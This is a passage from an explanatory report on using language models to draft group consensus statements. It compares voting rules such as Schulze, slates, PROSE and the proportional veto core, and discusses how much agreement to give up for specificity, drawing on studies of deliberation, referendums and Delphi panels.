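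With both scores, an organiser can keep the best-supported draft at each level of specificity instead of only the best-supported one overall. The group can then see how much support a more specific statement would lose. *Habermolt* (2026) describes another safeguard, for a system in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Any agent can add its own candidate statement when it judges that an important position is missing, though the candidate still has to win the ranking. This prevents one central model from controlling which statements are ranked.

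### Comparing AI text with party text

Studies that compare AI-written statements with human ones may not show whether AI can combine detail with broad support. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built AI agents to represent 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using the lawmakers' votes, speeches and other records. For 12 proposals that went to a popular vote, a language model wrote statements meant to cover the range of views within each party. The agents rated four candidate statements in each of five rounds, and the statement with the highest average rating went forward with the agents' critiques.

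The study then compared these AI statements with the parties' press releases by counting how many factions within a party each text represented. It grouped lawmakers into factions by voting record, and a text counted as representing a faction if the agents for those lawmakers gave it a high enough average rating. The AI statements represented clearly more factions than the press releases on 9 of 10 proposals for the centrist party Die Mitte and 10 of 12 for the Social Democrats, but only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

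Gudiño-Rosero limited the AI statements to 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, so they could not win by being longer, but he did not hold specificity constant. In the one pair of texts he prints, Die Mitte's press release opposes a climate fund and gives its cost as up to 9.5 billion francs a year. It also lists about 2 billion francs already going to climate protection and the energy transition, and 600 million to biodiversity. The AI statement opposes the same fund but gives no figures, and warns instead of "fiscal overreach" and weaker accountability.

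Both texts rule out the same fund, so the AI statement is not less specific just because it leaves out the figures on costs and existing spending. But its reasons are more general, and more lawmakers may recognise them as their own. The comparison cannot separate the effect of covering people's views better from the appeal of looser wording.

The ratings also came from agents, not from lawmakers or voters. A model rated the press releases again using the lawmakers' later speeches instead of the agents' records. The correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.68 for the Social Democrats to 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. A party may also use press releases to look united.

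Bakker and colleagues' comparison with human writing has a similar weakness. Participants preferred the system's best draft to the best opinion by another member of their group 65% of the time, but those members had been stating their own views, not looking for agreement. In a fair test, a person and a model would write statements that settle the same list of questions, and the same voters would vote on both.

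### Ballots that show consequences

An organiser can find out what people think they are approving by adding a few concrete outcomes to the ballot. The DELTA questions can serve as a model. If the statement is "Raise the minimum wage" and the current minimum is £12.50, the ballot might list a rise to £12.60, a rise to £14 by 2029, and a rise to £14 that excludes apprentices. Voters then say whether the statement permits each outcome and whether they would accept it.

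Suppose 80 of 100 people approve the statement, and 50 of them say that it permits £12.60 but that they would not accept so small a rise. Those 50 approvals depend on the government doing more than the text requires. The organiser could add a minimum figure and see whether the other 30 still approve.

The two questions must stay separate, because people's preferences affect how they read a text. The outcomes should include both hoped-for and feared results, as the list of possible actions does, because a list of only alarming cases would lower approval. In Dong and colleagues' speech study, raters took about 27 seconds to judge a case. At that rate, five outcomes would add two or three minutes to a ballot, and slightly more with the question about acceptance.

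Recording how strongly people agree is even quicker. Bakker and colleagues report that in 41% of the discussions that began with people on both sides, one of the system's statements won unanimous support, meaning that every member agreed at least somewhat. That is a real achievement, but readers would also need the share who strongly agreed to judge how firm the support is.

Pass votes also need a follow-up question. Someone may pass because they have no opinion, because they cannot tell what the statement means, or because their answer depends on a missing detail. If many people choose the last reason, a more specific version might win their agreement.

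People who vote against a statement can say what would change their minds. Agora instructs GPT-4.1 to explain what might make an interviewee more likely to agree, but the students never saw those explanations directly. An organiser can ask the real opponents, "What is the smallest change that would lead you to approve this?" The shop owner would ask for tax relief. She might exaggerate, so the organiser should put the changed version to a vote. That vote should include the people who approved the original, since they may dislike the concession.

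### A randomised test of graded versions

Randomly assigning voters to versions of a statement that range from general to specific is a better way to estimate how much agreement the statement loses when a detail is added, because the people who see each version are alike on average. These remedies don't measure that loss by themselves, and Dong and colleagues' evidence can't settle it either because it is correlational. The organiser could run the test as follows.

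1. **Write the versions.** Check them against the list of possible actions, to make sure that none permits anything the previous one ruled out. Give every version the same background information and the same named sponsor.
2. **Fix the opinion groups first.** Use people's votes on other statements, so that the test itself cannot change who belongs to which group.
3. **Assign versions at random within each group.** Each person votes on one version before seeing any other, because people who see several may judge them against each other.
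4. **Record the full answer.** Offer "strongly approve", "approve", "disapprove", "strongly disapprove" and "pass", then ask why people passed or disapproved.
5. **Show the consequences after the vote.** With enough participants, the organiser can show them before the vote to a random half, to see whether approval of the general version depends on people not thinking about what it permits.
6. **Write down the analysis in advance.** State how passes will count and how large a loss would matter.
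7. **Show a second version at the end.** Analyse these votes separately. They reveal which people change their minds, which a comparison of totals would miss.

Suppose an organiser tests four versions of a statement in two opinion groups of equal size. Version 1 is "Raise the minimum wage". Version 2 adds "to £14 an hour", version 3 adds "by April 2029", and version 4 adds "with payroll tax relief for firms with fewer than ten staff".

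The sample size depends on the smallest slope worth detecting, where the slope *b* is the average change in approval per added detail. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed for each version in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (5*b*²).

Here *p* is the approval share, and 0.5 is the cautious choice. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection. The 5 is the sum of the squared distances of the version numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 from their average of 2.5. Detecting a loss of four percentage points per detail requires an *n* of 7.84 × 0.25 / (5 × 0.0016), or 245. Rounding up to 250 gives 2,000 people in all.

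Detecting the effect of one detail takes more people. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% between two neighbouring versions in one group, the organiser would need about 385 people per version in that group, or 3,080 in total across all versions and groups. With 250 people per version in each group, only a change of at least about 12 or 13 points is likely to be detected.

The invented results below come from 250 people per version in each group. All percentages include people who passed.

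| Version | Group A: approve | Group B: approve | Group B: strongly approve | Group B: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the minimum wage | 80% | 60% | 8% | 20% |
| 2. ...to £14 an hour | 82% | 42% | 14% | 6% |
| 3. ...by April 2029 | 80% | 40% | 14% | 6% |
| 4. ...with tax relief for small firms | 76% | 56% | 24% | 4% |

The slope for Group B is

*b* = (−1.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 40 + 1.5 × 56) / 5 = −1.4,

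or a loss of 1.4 percentage points per detail. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 1.3. Group A has exactly the same slope, although its approval barely moved. In Group B, naming £14 lost 18 points and promising the tax relief won back 16. Both changes are too large to put down to chance, and the slope hides them because they nearly cancel out. An organiser should therefore look at every step before quoting a slope.

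A slope indistinguishable from zero also does not prove that the details did not lower approval. Group B has the lowest approval for every version, so the group minimum is its approval, which falls from 60% for version 1 to 56% for version 4. Given the sample size, the true change could be anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 5. If the organiser had decided beforehand that a loss of 10 points would be too much, this test has not ruled out a loss that large.

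If the organiser leaves out passes, Group B's approval is 75% for version 1 and 58% for version 4, so the detail appears to lower approval by 17 points instead of 4. Both calculations are correct. The 4-point figure counts approvals among everyone asked, while the 17-point figure counts them only among people who took a side. Version 4 has fewer approvals than version 1 in Group B but three times as many strong ones, so an organiser who needs active supporters might prefer it on either calculation.

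The slope also depends on how the organiser numbers the versions. If each added detail counts as one step, the date and the figure count equally, even if the figure rules out six actions on the list and the date only one. Plotting approval against the number of actions ruled out is a useful check. The order in which details are added also matters, because tax relief might win few votes if it came before the figure that small firms fear.

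The test measures how much these particular details reduce agreement, not how much specificity reduces it in general. To learn whether Group B objects to £14 or to any figure, the organiser can add a second series that uses £13, assigned at random alongside the first.

The version that does best in such a test will probably have done so partly by luck, so the organiser should test the chosen wording again on people who did not take part and publish that result.

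## Choosing one statement for everyone or several for different groups

After testing, an organiser often has several usable drafts, some general and some specific, and the votes on each. The organiser then needs a voting rule to decide what to publish. A specific statement that loses under one rule may win under another, even with the same votes.

### The same votes under four rules

Suppose 20 people vote on low pay in a country where the minimum wage is £12.50. Group A has 12 members, mostly employees, and Group B has eight, mostly owners of small firms. They vote on four statements:

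- **Fair wages:** "Wages should be fair."
- **Plain £15:** "Raise the minimum wage to £15 an hour by April 2029."
- **Package:** "Raise the minimum wage to £14 an hour by April 2029, with payroll tax relief for firms with fewer than ten staff."
- **Top-up:** "Keep the minimum wage at £12.50 and top up low pay to £15 an hour through the tax system."

Each person ranks all four and approves the top two or three.

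| Voters | Group | Ranking, best first | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | Plain £15, Package, Fair wages, Top-up | Top three |
| 3 | A | Plain £15, Fair wages, Package, Top-up | Top two |
| 3 | B | Top-up, Package, Fair wages, Plain £15 | Top three |
| 3 | B | Top-up, Package, Fair wages, Plain £15 | Top two |
| 2 | B | Top-up, Fair wages, Package, Plain £15 | Top two |

The next table shows how the statements do under each rule, with the winners in bold.

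| Rule | Fair wages | Plain £15 | Package | Top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | **85%** | 60% | 75% | 40% |
| Group minimum | 63% | 0% | **75%** | 0% |
| Schulze (rivals beaten head to head) | 1 | **3** | 2 | 0 |
| Slate of five (places won) | 0 | **3** | 0 | **2** |

Total approval picks Fair wages, which nobody ranks first but few people mind.

The package wins under the group minimum because three owners in Group B reject Fair wages. Under the multiplied score in Polis, Fair wages would win instead, by about 0.56 to 0.50.

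The Schulze rule uses voters' rankings to find which statement in each pair more of them prefer. A statement that wins all its comparisons wins overall. Plain £15 does so here, by 12 votes to 8 each time, even though all eight members of Group B rank it last. If no statement wins every comparison, the rule also counts indirect wins, where one statement beats a second that beats a third, and rates each chain by its weakest win.

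A slate of five has one place for every four people. Plain £15 gets three places and Top-up gets two, so everyone's first choice is on the slate. Both statements are specific, and they contradict each other.

### Building a slate

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to produce a slate of statements from people's written opinions. It uses voting theory to design a procedure and prove that it is fair, assuming that a language model can always write the best statement for a group and perfectly predict how any person would rate any statement. The paper then tests how closely a real model meets these assumptions.

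Their standard of fairness is called balanced justified representation. A slate of *k* statements for *n* people meets the standard if the organiser can assign each person to one statement, with equal numbers per statement, so that no group can complain. A group can complain if it has at least *n*/*k* people who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below it. If Plain £15 filled all five places in the example, the eight members of Group B could complain, because they would all rate Top-up far higher and a complaint needs only four people.

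The procedure fills the slate one statement at a time. It searches for the statement that a group of *n*/*k* remaining people like most, judging each possible group by its least satisfied member. It adds that statement, sets the group aside, and repeats the search with everyone else.

The number of statements chosen therefore determines how widely people must agree on each one. A single statement has to be acceptable to even the least satisfied participant, so it includes only what everyone can accept. If five are chosen, each has to suit only a fifth of the participants and can include a figure or condition that the rest would reject.

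Fish and colleagues' design also favours specificity by giving each person a claim to one statement that captures their whole view. They argue that if several statements that each captured part of that view could count together, the slate would consist of vague, inoffensive statements.

GPT-4o could write a good statement for a given set of people but was poor at finding people who agreed with each other, so the researchers used clustering for that step. They included some clusters of only five or ten people, because they expected smaller, more like-minded groups to produce more specific statements.

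In a test of the method on abortion, 100 Americans wrote about their views, and the system produced five statements: three supporting abortion rights, one opposing abortion, and one expressing discomfort with abortion but supporting its legality in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers matched 20 of these people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

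Much of this success comes from having five statements to choose from. GPT-4o also wrote a rival slate from a single prompt containing everyone's answers, and 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. Matched statements on the main slate had an average rating of 5.31, compared with 2.74 across all ten statements and all participants, so people found one statement that described them well among others that mostly did not. The ratings measured how well a statement described someone's opinion, not whether they would accept it as policy.

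### Charging for length

A slate of five long statements may be more than anyone will read, and five may be the wrong number for the way opinion divides. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same main title, introduces PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which limits the slate's total word count instead of fixing the number of statements.

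Each participant in effect gets an equal share of the words. If *n* people share *B* words, a statement of *c* words needs *cn*/*B* supporters, rounded up. With 20 voters and 60 words, "Wages should be fair" needs two supporters, Plain £15 needs four and the package needs eight. This rule also keeps a slate from making a small group look large. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would represent both views but misrepresent how many people hold each. Under the word-based standard, the majority view must fill nine-tenths of the slate.

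PROSE works as follows.

1. It starts with a high approval level, 5.5 on a six-point scale, and a generous maximum length.
2. It groups people with similar views in several ways, and GPT-4o writes a statement for each group within the length limit. Earlier drafts that fit the limit stay in the running.
3. GPT-4o predicts how much each remaining person approves each draft, and the system takes the draft with the most supporters at the current level.
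4. If the draft has enough supporters for its length, it joins the slate, and the system sets aside as many of them as the length requires. Otherwise the system tries a shorter length.
5. When no length works, the system lowers the approval level and tries again, until everyone has a statement.

Boehmer and colleagues found that language models rated short, generic statements too favourably, so they built in a penalty. GPT-4o scores each statement from 1 to 6 for agreement and again for specificity, and the final score is

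agreement − (6 − specificity)/5.

A generic statement that scores 5.5 for agreement and 1 for specificity gets a final score of 4.5, which ranks it below a more detailed statement that scores 5 for agreement and 4 for specificity and gets 4.6. The prompt for writing statements also specifies a "VERY HIGH" level of detail. The system sets a minimum length of ten words for drug reviews and eight for ideas from Bowling Green, but drops these minimums at the lowest approval level.

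These measures did not reliably produce specific statements. GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed, and 15 of the 19 statements on the Bowling Green slate have eight words or fewer, including "Fund arts education now" and "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions". Six of the 19 concern traffic. A much simpler method, which clustered people once and wrote one statement per cluster, produced a request for a traffic circle on Fairview Avenue at Kereiakes Park.

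One cause is that the algorithm can add a short statement to the slate early because a few people give it very high approval. A longer statement that would have suited a larger group then lacks supporters, because the algorithm has already set some of them aside. The specificity score also measures how many of a person's own details a statement repeats, so a statement that rules out very little can still score high. Length is a poor measure of specificity too, since "£14 by 2029" is specific but only three words long.

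Boehmer and colleagues compared PROSE with four simpler methods on four datasets. Three contained 80 drug reviews each, and the fourth contained comments by 41 people from Bowling Green. The table gives the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements captured their views. It also gives the share of 100 test statements that exposed a group with a valid complaint about the slate. "Best rival" is the simpler method that did best on each measure.

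| Dataset | Score: PROSE | Score: best rival | Complaints: PROSE | Complaints: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, ratings evenly spread | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE had the highest average score on every dataset, though two of its leads on the obesity drug could be due to chance. GPT-4o scored the slates, using a different prompt from the one PROSE used, and no participant rated them. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o score statements that Bowling Green residents had already voted on. For 84% of the 51 residents tested, it gave higher average scores to statements they had supported than to ones they had opposed. That is much better than guessing, but it only shows that GPT-4o can usually tell likes from dislikes,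 and the differences in the table are finer than that.

### When someone has to decide

The slate in the 20-person example is specific because nobody had to agree with the other group's statement. But a government cannot raise the minimum wage to £15 and also keep it at £12.50, so a minister would still have to choose between them. Publishing either statement as what the group agrees on would also be wrong, since a place on a slate of five requires the support of only one person in five.

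A slate is also a poor shortlist for choosing a single statement. In a run-off between its two statements, Plain £15 would beat Top-up by 12 votes to 8. The package, which 15 people approve, would not be on the ballot, because hardly any method that gives people their favourites will include everybody's second choice.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a third option, a lottery over statements. Its odds are fair in that no group could use its share of the probability to do better for its own members. If the 20 voters cared only about their first choices, Plain £15 would have a 60% chance and Top-up 40%. The draw would still pick one statement that a large group dislikes, and few governments would set a wage by lottery.

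For a single text, Blair and Larson look for the statement that best suits the least satisfied participant. This is like a group minimum in which each person is a separate group. Their system builds the text a few letters or a word at a time. If the search covers only the next word, it may favor vague words that commit to nothing. A search several words ahead may find a qualification that makes a controversial proposal acceptable, such as tax relief after "£14 an hour".

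On three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, the best search method produced statements that scored much better than the machine's own. The score measured how predictable a statement was to a language model given the least satisfied participant's opinion. Stock phrases are also predictable, so a good score does not show that a statement takes a specific position. Part of the gap may also arise because the search optimized this score directly and the Habermas Machine's statements came from an older model.

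### Giving minorities a veto

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the Schulze rule is unsuitable for finding common ground because a slight majority can override everyone else. The Habermas Machine uses this rule to count ranked-choice votes. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the machine's winning statements on average, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every discussion.

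They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core consists of the statements that no coalition, meaning any set of voters, can block. A coalition can block a statement if its share of the voters, plus the share of the pool that every member prefers to that statement, is more than 100%. A coalition of 30% of the voters therefore has to prefer more than 70% of the pool, while a coalition of 60% has to prefer more than 40%.

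In the 20-person example, the eight members of Group B are 40% of the voters, and they all prefer the other three statements, 75% of the pool, to Plain £15. These shares add up to 115%, which is over 100%, so Group B blocks Plain £15. Group A blocks Top-up in the same way, since its members are 60% of the voters and all prefer the other 75% of the pool. No coalition can block the package or Fair wages, so those two statements make up the core.

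The organiser still has to choose between them. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a scoring rule such as the Borda count, which here gives a statement three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The package gets 35 points and Fair wages gets 25. Plain £15 has the highest score, 36, but the veto has already removed it.

Unlike the group minimum, this method works without predefined opinion groups. Any set of people who dislike a statement for their own reasons can block it if there are enough of them and they agree on enough alternatives.

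For large or unlimited pools, Chooi and colleagues allow a margin *ε*. If *T* is the number of people in the coalition, *n* the number of voters and *μ* the share of the pool that the whole coalition prefers, the coalition blocks a statement when

*μ* > 1 − *T*/*n* + *ε*.

The smallest margin that would protect a statement from every coalition measures how far the statement falls short of common ground. This margin is 0 for the package and Fair wages, 0.15 for Plain £15 and 0.35 for Top-up.

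Tessler and colleagues used Schulze because it is clone-proof, meaning that adding near-identical copies of a statement, which every voter ranks together, does not help or hurt the other statements. Chooi and colleagues respond with an example in which a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze selects the insult. With a veto, any group larger than 1% of the voters can block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99% of the statements.

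### Whether a veto favours general statements

A veto seems likely to help platitudes, since people rarely rank them last. In the example, no voter ranks "Wages should be fair" last. But a coalition can still block a platitude if its members prefer enough specific statements to it. Fifteen of the 20 voters (75%) prefer the package, which makes up 25% of the pool, to Fair wages. Blocking Fair wages would require these two shares to total more than 100%. They total exactly 100%, so it narrowly survives.

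Adding a second version of the package to the pool would reverse that. Suppose the new version has slightly different tax relief and everyone ranks it next to the first. The two versions are now 40% of a pool of five. The same 15 people have a total of 115%, so they can block Fair wages, which leaves only versions of the package in the core.

Suppose the organiser instead asks a language model for drafts that nobody will mind, and it writes nine more statements like "Wages should be fair". The pool now has 13 statements, ten of them platitudes. Five of the 20 voters prefer all ten to the package. Although they are only 25% of the voters, they can block the package because the platitudes make up 77% of the pool. Groups A and B still block Top-up and Plain £15, so a platitude is certain to win.

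The voters' opinions are the same in all three cases, so a veto favours whichever kind of statement is most common in the pool, provided enough people prefer that kind. Participants who can submit statements freely could exploit this by submitting many versions of the one they like. Schulze would pick Plain £15 in all three cases, since copies do not affect the method's result.

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of the pool of statements matters and that voters need to find it broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, drawing a participant at random and writing a statement from that person's point of view, so that the pool reflects the group. An organiser concerned about specificity could also fix the mix in advance, for example with equal numbers of general, moderately specific and very specific drafts on each proposal.

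### How the rules compare in simulations

The veto core can work for very large groups. In one algorithm, an organiser draws statements and voters at random, and the voters take turns striking out their least favourite statement until one is left. The number of draws does not depend on the size of the population, but a formal guarantee with 95% confidence that the remaining statement is in the veto core, within a margin of 0.1, requires nearly 10,800 statements and about as many voters.

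Much smaller samples were enough in the researchers' simulations. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 Americans with varied backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The voting rules used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The table gives the margin *ε*, in percentage points, by which the chosen statements fell short of common ground on abortion, the most divisive topic.

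| Rule | Average shortfall | Shortfall at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| A rule designed to stay in the veto core | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Borda | 0.8 | 14.3 |
| Schulze | 1.1 | 14.3 |
| Instant runoff | 2.0 | 23.3 |
| Most first choices | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 31.0 |

The veto rule was bound to do well because the measure was taken from the rule's own definition. The Schulze method's average shortfall was also small, so the case against it depends mainly on rare bad results. On all six topics, choosing the statement with the most first choices did worse than picking one at random, which suggests that people's favourites are often divisive. Chooi and colleagues found that the rules performed in the same order on several sets of real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine experiments.

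They also gave a language model only the topic and asked it to write a compromise. For the mixed population, its text on abortion did about as well as the statement chosen with the Schulze method. For a population of conservatives, its shortfall was 28 percentage points, compared with 18 for a random statement. Text that a model writes as a compromise can be far from what a particular group would accept.

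None of this shows whether a veto favours specific statements. The prompt asked every simulated person for a "bridging" statement of two to four sentences, so the pool probably contained few blunt proposals or one-line platitudes. The researchers also did not measure specificity. An organiser could test this by adding more and less specific versions of the same statement to the pool and checking which ones stay in the core.

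### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Show officials the range of views in a group | A slate, with the number of people each statement represents | Whether it leaves out a compromise that many would accept |
| Find one text that known rival groups can accept | Group minimum | How the organiser defined the groups |
| Find one text when any minority might have strong objections | Veto core, then Borda among the survivors | The mix of general and specific drafts in the pool |
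| Choose between workable options when the losers can live with any of them | Schulze | How many people would reject the winner |
| Cut hundreds of statements down to a shortlist | Total approval, applied separately at each level of specificity | Whether any group rejects a shortlisted statement |

Some consultations need one rule to show where people stand and another to choose a compromise. An organiser might publish a slate after the first round, then invite everyone to propose compromises and use the group minimum or the veto core to choose one. The second round needs its own drafts because the slate is likely to omit compromises.

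A ballot that collects both rankings and approvals lets the organiser compare the rules afterwards, which is especially useful when a general statement wins. In the example, Fair wages has the highest total approval, but 15 of the 20 voters ranked the package above it. An organiser who saw only the approvals might conclude that the group preferred the general statement.

The organiser should announce the rule, and how the pool will be filled, before anyone votes. With these 20 ballots, someone who picked the rule after the vote could publish Fair wages, Plain £15 or the package as the group's choice.

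## Deciding how much agreement to give up for specificity

A voting rule picks the statement that does best, but that statement may still not be good enough to publish as the group's view. With the 20 ballots on low pay, an organiser would still have to decide whether 75% approval for the package is enough, and whether the package is a better choice than "Wages should be fair", which has 85%. People tend to argue about this in terms of legitimacy, a word they use for several things.

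Legitimacy can mean the right to decide. Parliament has the right to set a minimum wage, but the participants in a consultation don't, however many of them agree, unless parliament has promised to follow the result. Legitimacy can also mean acceptance by people who wanted a different outcome, or a fair procedure in which everyone affected had a chance to take part, object and get an answer.

Approval figures bear mainly on whether people will accept a result, which is separate from whether the group had the right to decide it. A court may have the right to strike down a popular law, and do so after a fair hearing, yet half the country may still refuse to accept the ruling. Similarly, ten more points of approval may make a result easier to live with, but they don't give a self-selected group the right to set other people's pay, or make up for never having invited the farmers.

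### Where a statement gets its authority

Someone who thinks authority comes from broad endorsement will be reluctant to give up any endorsement for more detail. A consultation can't fund or enforce its own result. Officials take notice of the result because many people support it, and on this view every point of approval lost makes it easier for them to ignore.

People may endorse a sentence without agreeing about anything else. Henrik Skaug Sætra makes this criticism of the Habermas Machine in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*. The machine's developers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or understand each other, so the machine may have found wording they could accept without resolving the underlying tensions. Such support could disappear as soon as somebody acts on the text.

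Defenders of endorsement can answer that people should vote on a text with substantive content, and that endorsement never required unanimity. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which derives principles for AI systems from people's reasons and values, counts a set of principles as a consensus if a plural community could reasonably accept it, even if some individuals do not endorse it. By that standard, a specific statement can be a consensus even if some people oppose it. However, somebody has to judge what is reasonable, because counting votes cannot establish that.

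A general statement can be useful without deciding anything. An agreed aim can keep two hostile groups talking, or keep a subject on the agenda until someone has a workable plan. Most general statements also rule something out, as "Raise the minimum wage" rules out a freeze. Others think that giving up agreement on a general statement loses nothing of value. If "Wages should be fair" permits everything a minister might do, they argue, 85% approval gives the minister no instruction, so it is no loss to fall to 60% in order to name a figure. They are right that this limits what organisers may claim. Organisers can publish such a text as a shared aim, but they shouldn't present it as a mandate for any particular policy.

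Some argue that a statement should fail if any group mostly objects to it, however high its total approval, so each group needs a floor, a minimum share of its members who must approve. Critics reply that a floor gives each group a veto, which favours the status quo. If owners of small firms can block every wage rise, the wage stays where it is, even though low-paid workers never approved that either. An organiser can reduce this bias by putting "no change" on the ballot and reporting whether it would clear the same floor. Setting the floor below half also helps, because a group can then block a statement only when a clear majority of its members reject it.

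### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to choose a threshold. They consider two costs that a person expects from group decisions. External costs come from other people's actions, including a majority overruling her. Decision-making costs come from taking part, such as the time and bargaining it requires.

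External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises. According to the book's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they reach zero at unanimity because nobody willingly lets others impose a cost that she can block. Decision-making costs rise as more people must agree. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, observes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if these were the only costs. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

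Buchanan and Tullock drew curves, but a simple formula shows how the balance works. Let *q* be the share of the group that must agree. Suppose that a person's external cost is *s*(1 − *q*), where *s* is what she would expect to lose if anyone could decide for everyone. Suppose also that her decision-making cost is *dq*², so that winning over the last few people is the most expensive part. The total,

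*s*(1 − *q*) + *dq*²,

is lowest when *q* = *s*/(2*d*), as long as that is no more than 1. If *d* is 10, the best threshold is 50% for *s* = 10, 60% for *s* = 12 and 75% for *s* = 15. Higher stakes call for more agreement. So does cheaper bargaining: if a language model can collect objections and redraft in minutes, and *d* falls from 10 to 8, the best threshold for *s* = 12 rises from 60% to 75%.

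The argument assumes that the vote settles what will happen. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter, gives the example of a driller with better equipment than most of the neighbours, who must decide whether to let a majority set drilling quotas. When the vote is on the quotas themselves, only a rule that requires everyone's consent would free this driller from all expected external costs. If the drillers instead unanimously approved "Drilling should be responsible" and an official then set the quotas, the driller would have no protection. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a general statement combines an easily reached unanimous vote with a later decision by one person, which has the external costs of a dictatorship.

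### Whether a larger majority wins over the losers

If approval matters because it brings acceptance, its value depends on how the losing side reacts. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2019) tested this in Norway with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly combine the features of a scenario to separate the effect of each. Respondents considered imaginary referendums on joining the European Union that differed in turnout, size of the majority and winning side, then said whether the government should follow the result.

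Arnesen (2019), in *How turnout majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result*, reports that turnout, majority size and outcome all affected whether respondents wanted the government to follow the result. The share who did ranged from virtually everyone to a quarter, depending on the combination. Respondents who disliked the outcome were much less likely to see it as a mandate, whatever the turnout and majority, and it took a larger majority to persuade them.

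The team repeated the experiment in France, Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden between May 2017 and January 2018 (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2019, *The Status Quo Bias in Referendums*). With 17,956 respondents, *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule* again found that both the margin and the turnout affected acceptance. It also found that people need more persuading to accept an unwanted change than an unwanted status quo. *Beyond the Ballot* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a consistent pattern across seven countries and adds that people worry about false majorities.

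These experiments tested hypothetical yes-or-no votes on one major subject, so they don't give a threshold for a statement about wages or traffic. The bias towards the status quo suggests, though, that a statement proposing a change needs more support than one that changes nothing. The effect of turnout is a reason to publish how many people voted on each statement, which on Polis may be a small fraction of the participants.

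A separate experiment in late 2018 asked 4,176 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain to rate the legitimacy of invented EU decisions from 1 to 7. Respondents rated decisions they agreed with 1.54 points higher than decisions they disagreed with. Learning that most people in their country and in the EU supported a decision, instead of opposing it, raised the rating by 0.35 points. Majority support therefore offset less than a quarter of the legitimacy a decision lost when respondents disagreed with it.

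In that experiment, ratings also differed little according to whether the EU had consulted the public or how many members of the European Parliament had voted in favour. This bears on the view that a fair procedure matters more than the size of the majority, which would favour 55% approval after a proper hearing over 90% for a draft that nobody could amend. Supporters of this view can reasonably reply that a procedure can be unfair even if people don't notice, and that reading a sentence about a consultation is very different from taking part in one. These replies defend fair procedure as a matter of right, but an organiser who expects it to reconcile the losers to a detail they hate will probably be disappointed.

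### Percentages in medicine and objections in engineering

Medical researchers who run Delphi studies usually define consensus as a percentage of experts in agreement. In these studies, a panel of experts rates statements over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 Delphi studies and found that 81% defined consensus this way.

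No standard sets the percentage of agreement that counts as consensus. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a plan for a Delphi study of Norwegian nursing staff, notes that definitions typically range from 51% to 100%, and that 70%, 75% and 80% are common in the health sciences. The study's threshold is 80%, chosen because earlier studies had used similar figures. How much consensus a threshold produces also depends on the rating scale. Schifano and Niederberger cite a comparison in which a 75% threshold produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point scale, where a different number of points counted as agreement.

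They also cite a finding that longer and more abstract statements draw more moderate judgments. Similarly, fewer people agreed strongly with the Habermas Machine's more ambiguous statements, and more agreed slightly. If mild agreement counts towards a cut-off, an abstract statement can pass without anyone caring much about the result. A panel can guard against this by also asking whether its members agree with the evidence for a statement. In *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, a statement passed only if at least 75% of the experts agreed with both.

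The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, does not require a set percentage of participants to agree. It seeks "rough consensus", which, according to *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), depends on whether the group has answered every objection. Under an older IETF rule, 51% agreement is not enough for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. Resnick disagrees even with this rule, because counting supporters can lead a group to overlook an important minority view.

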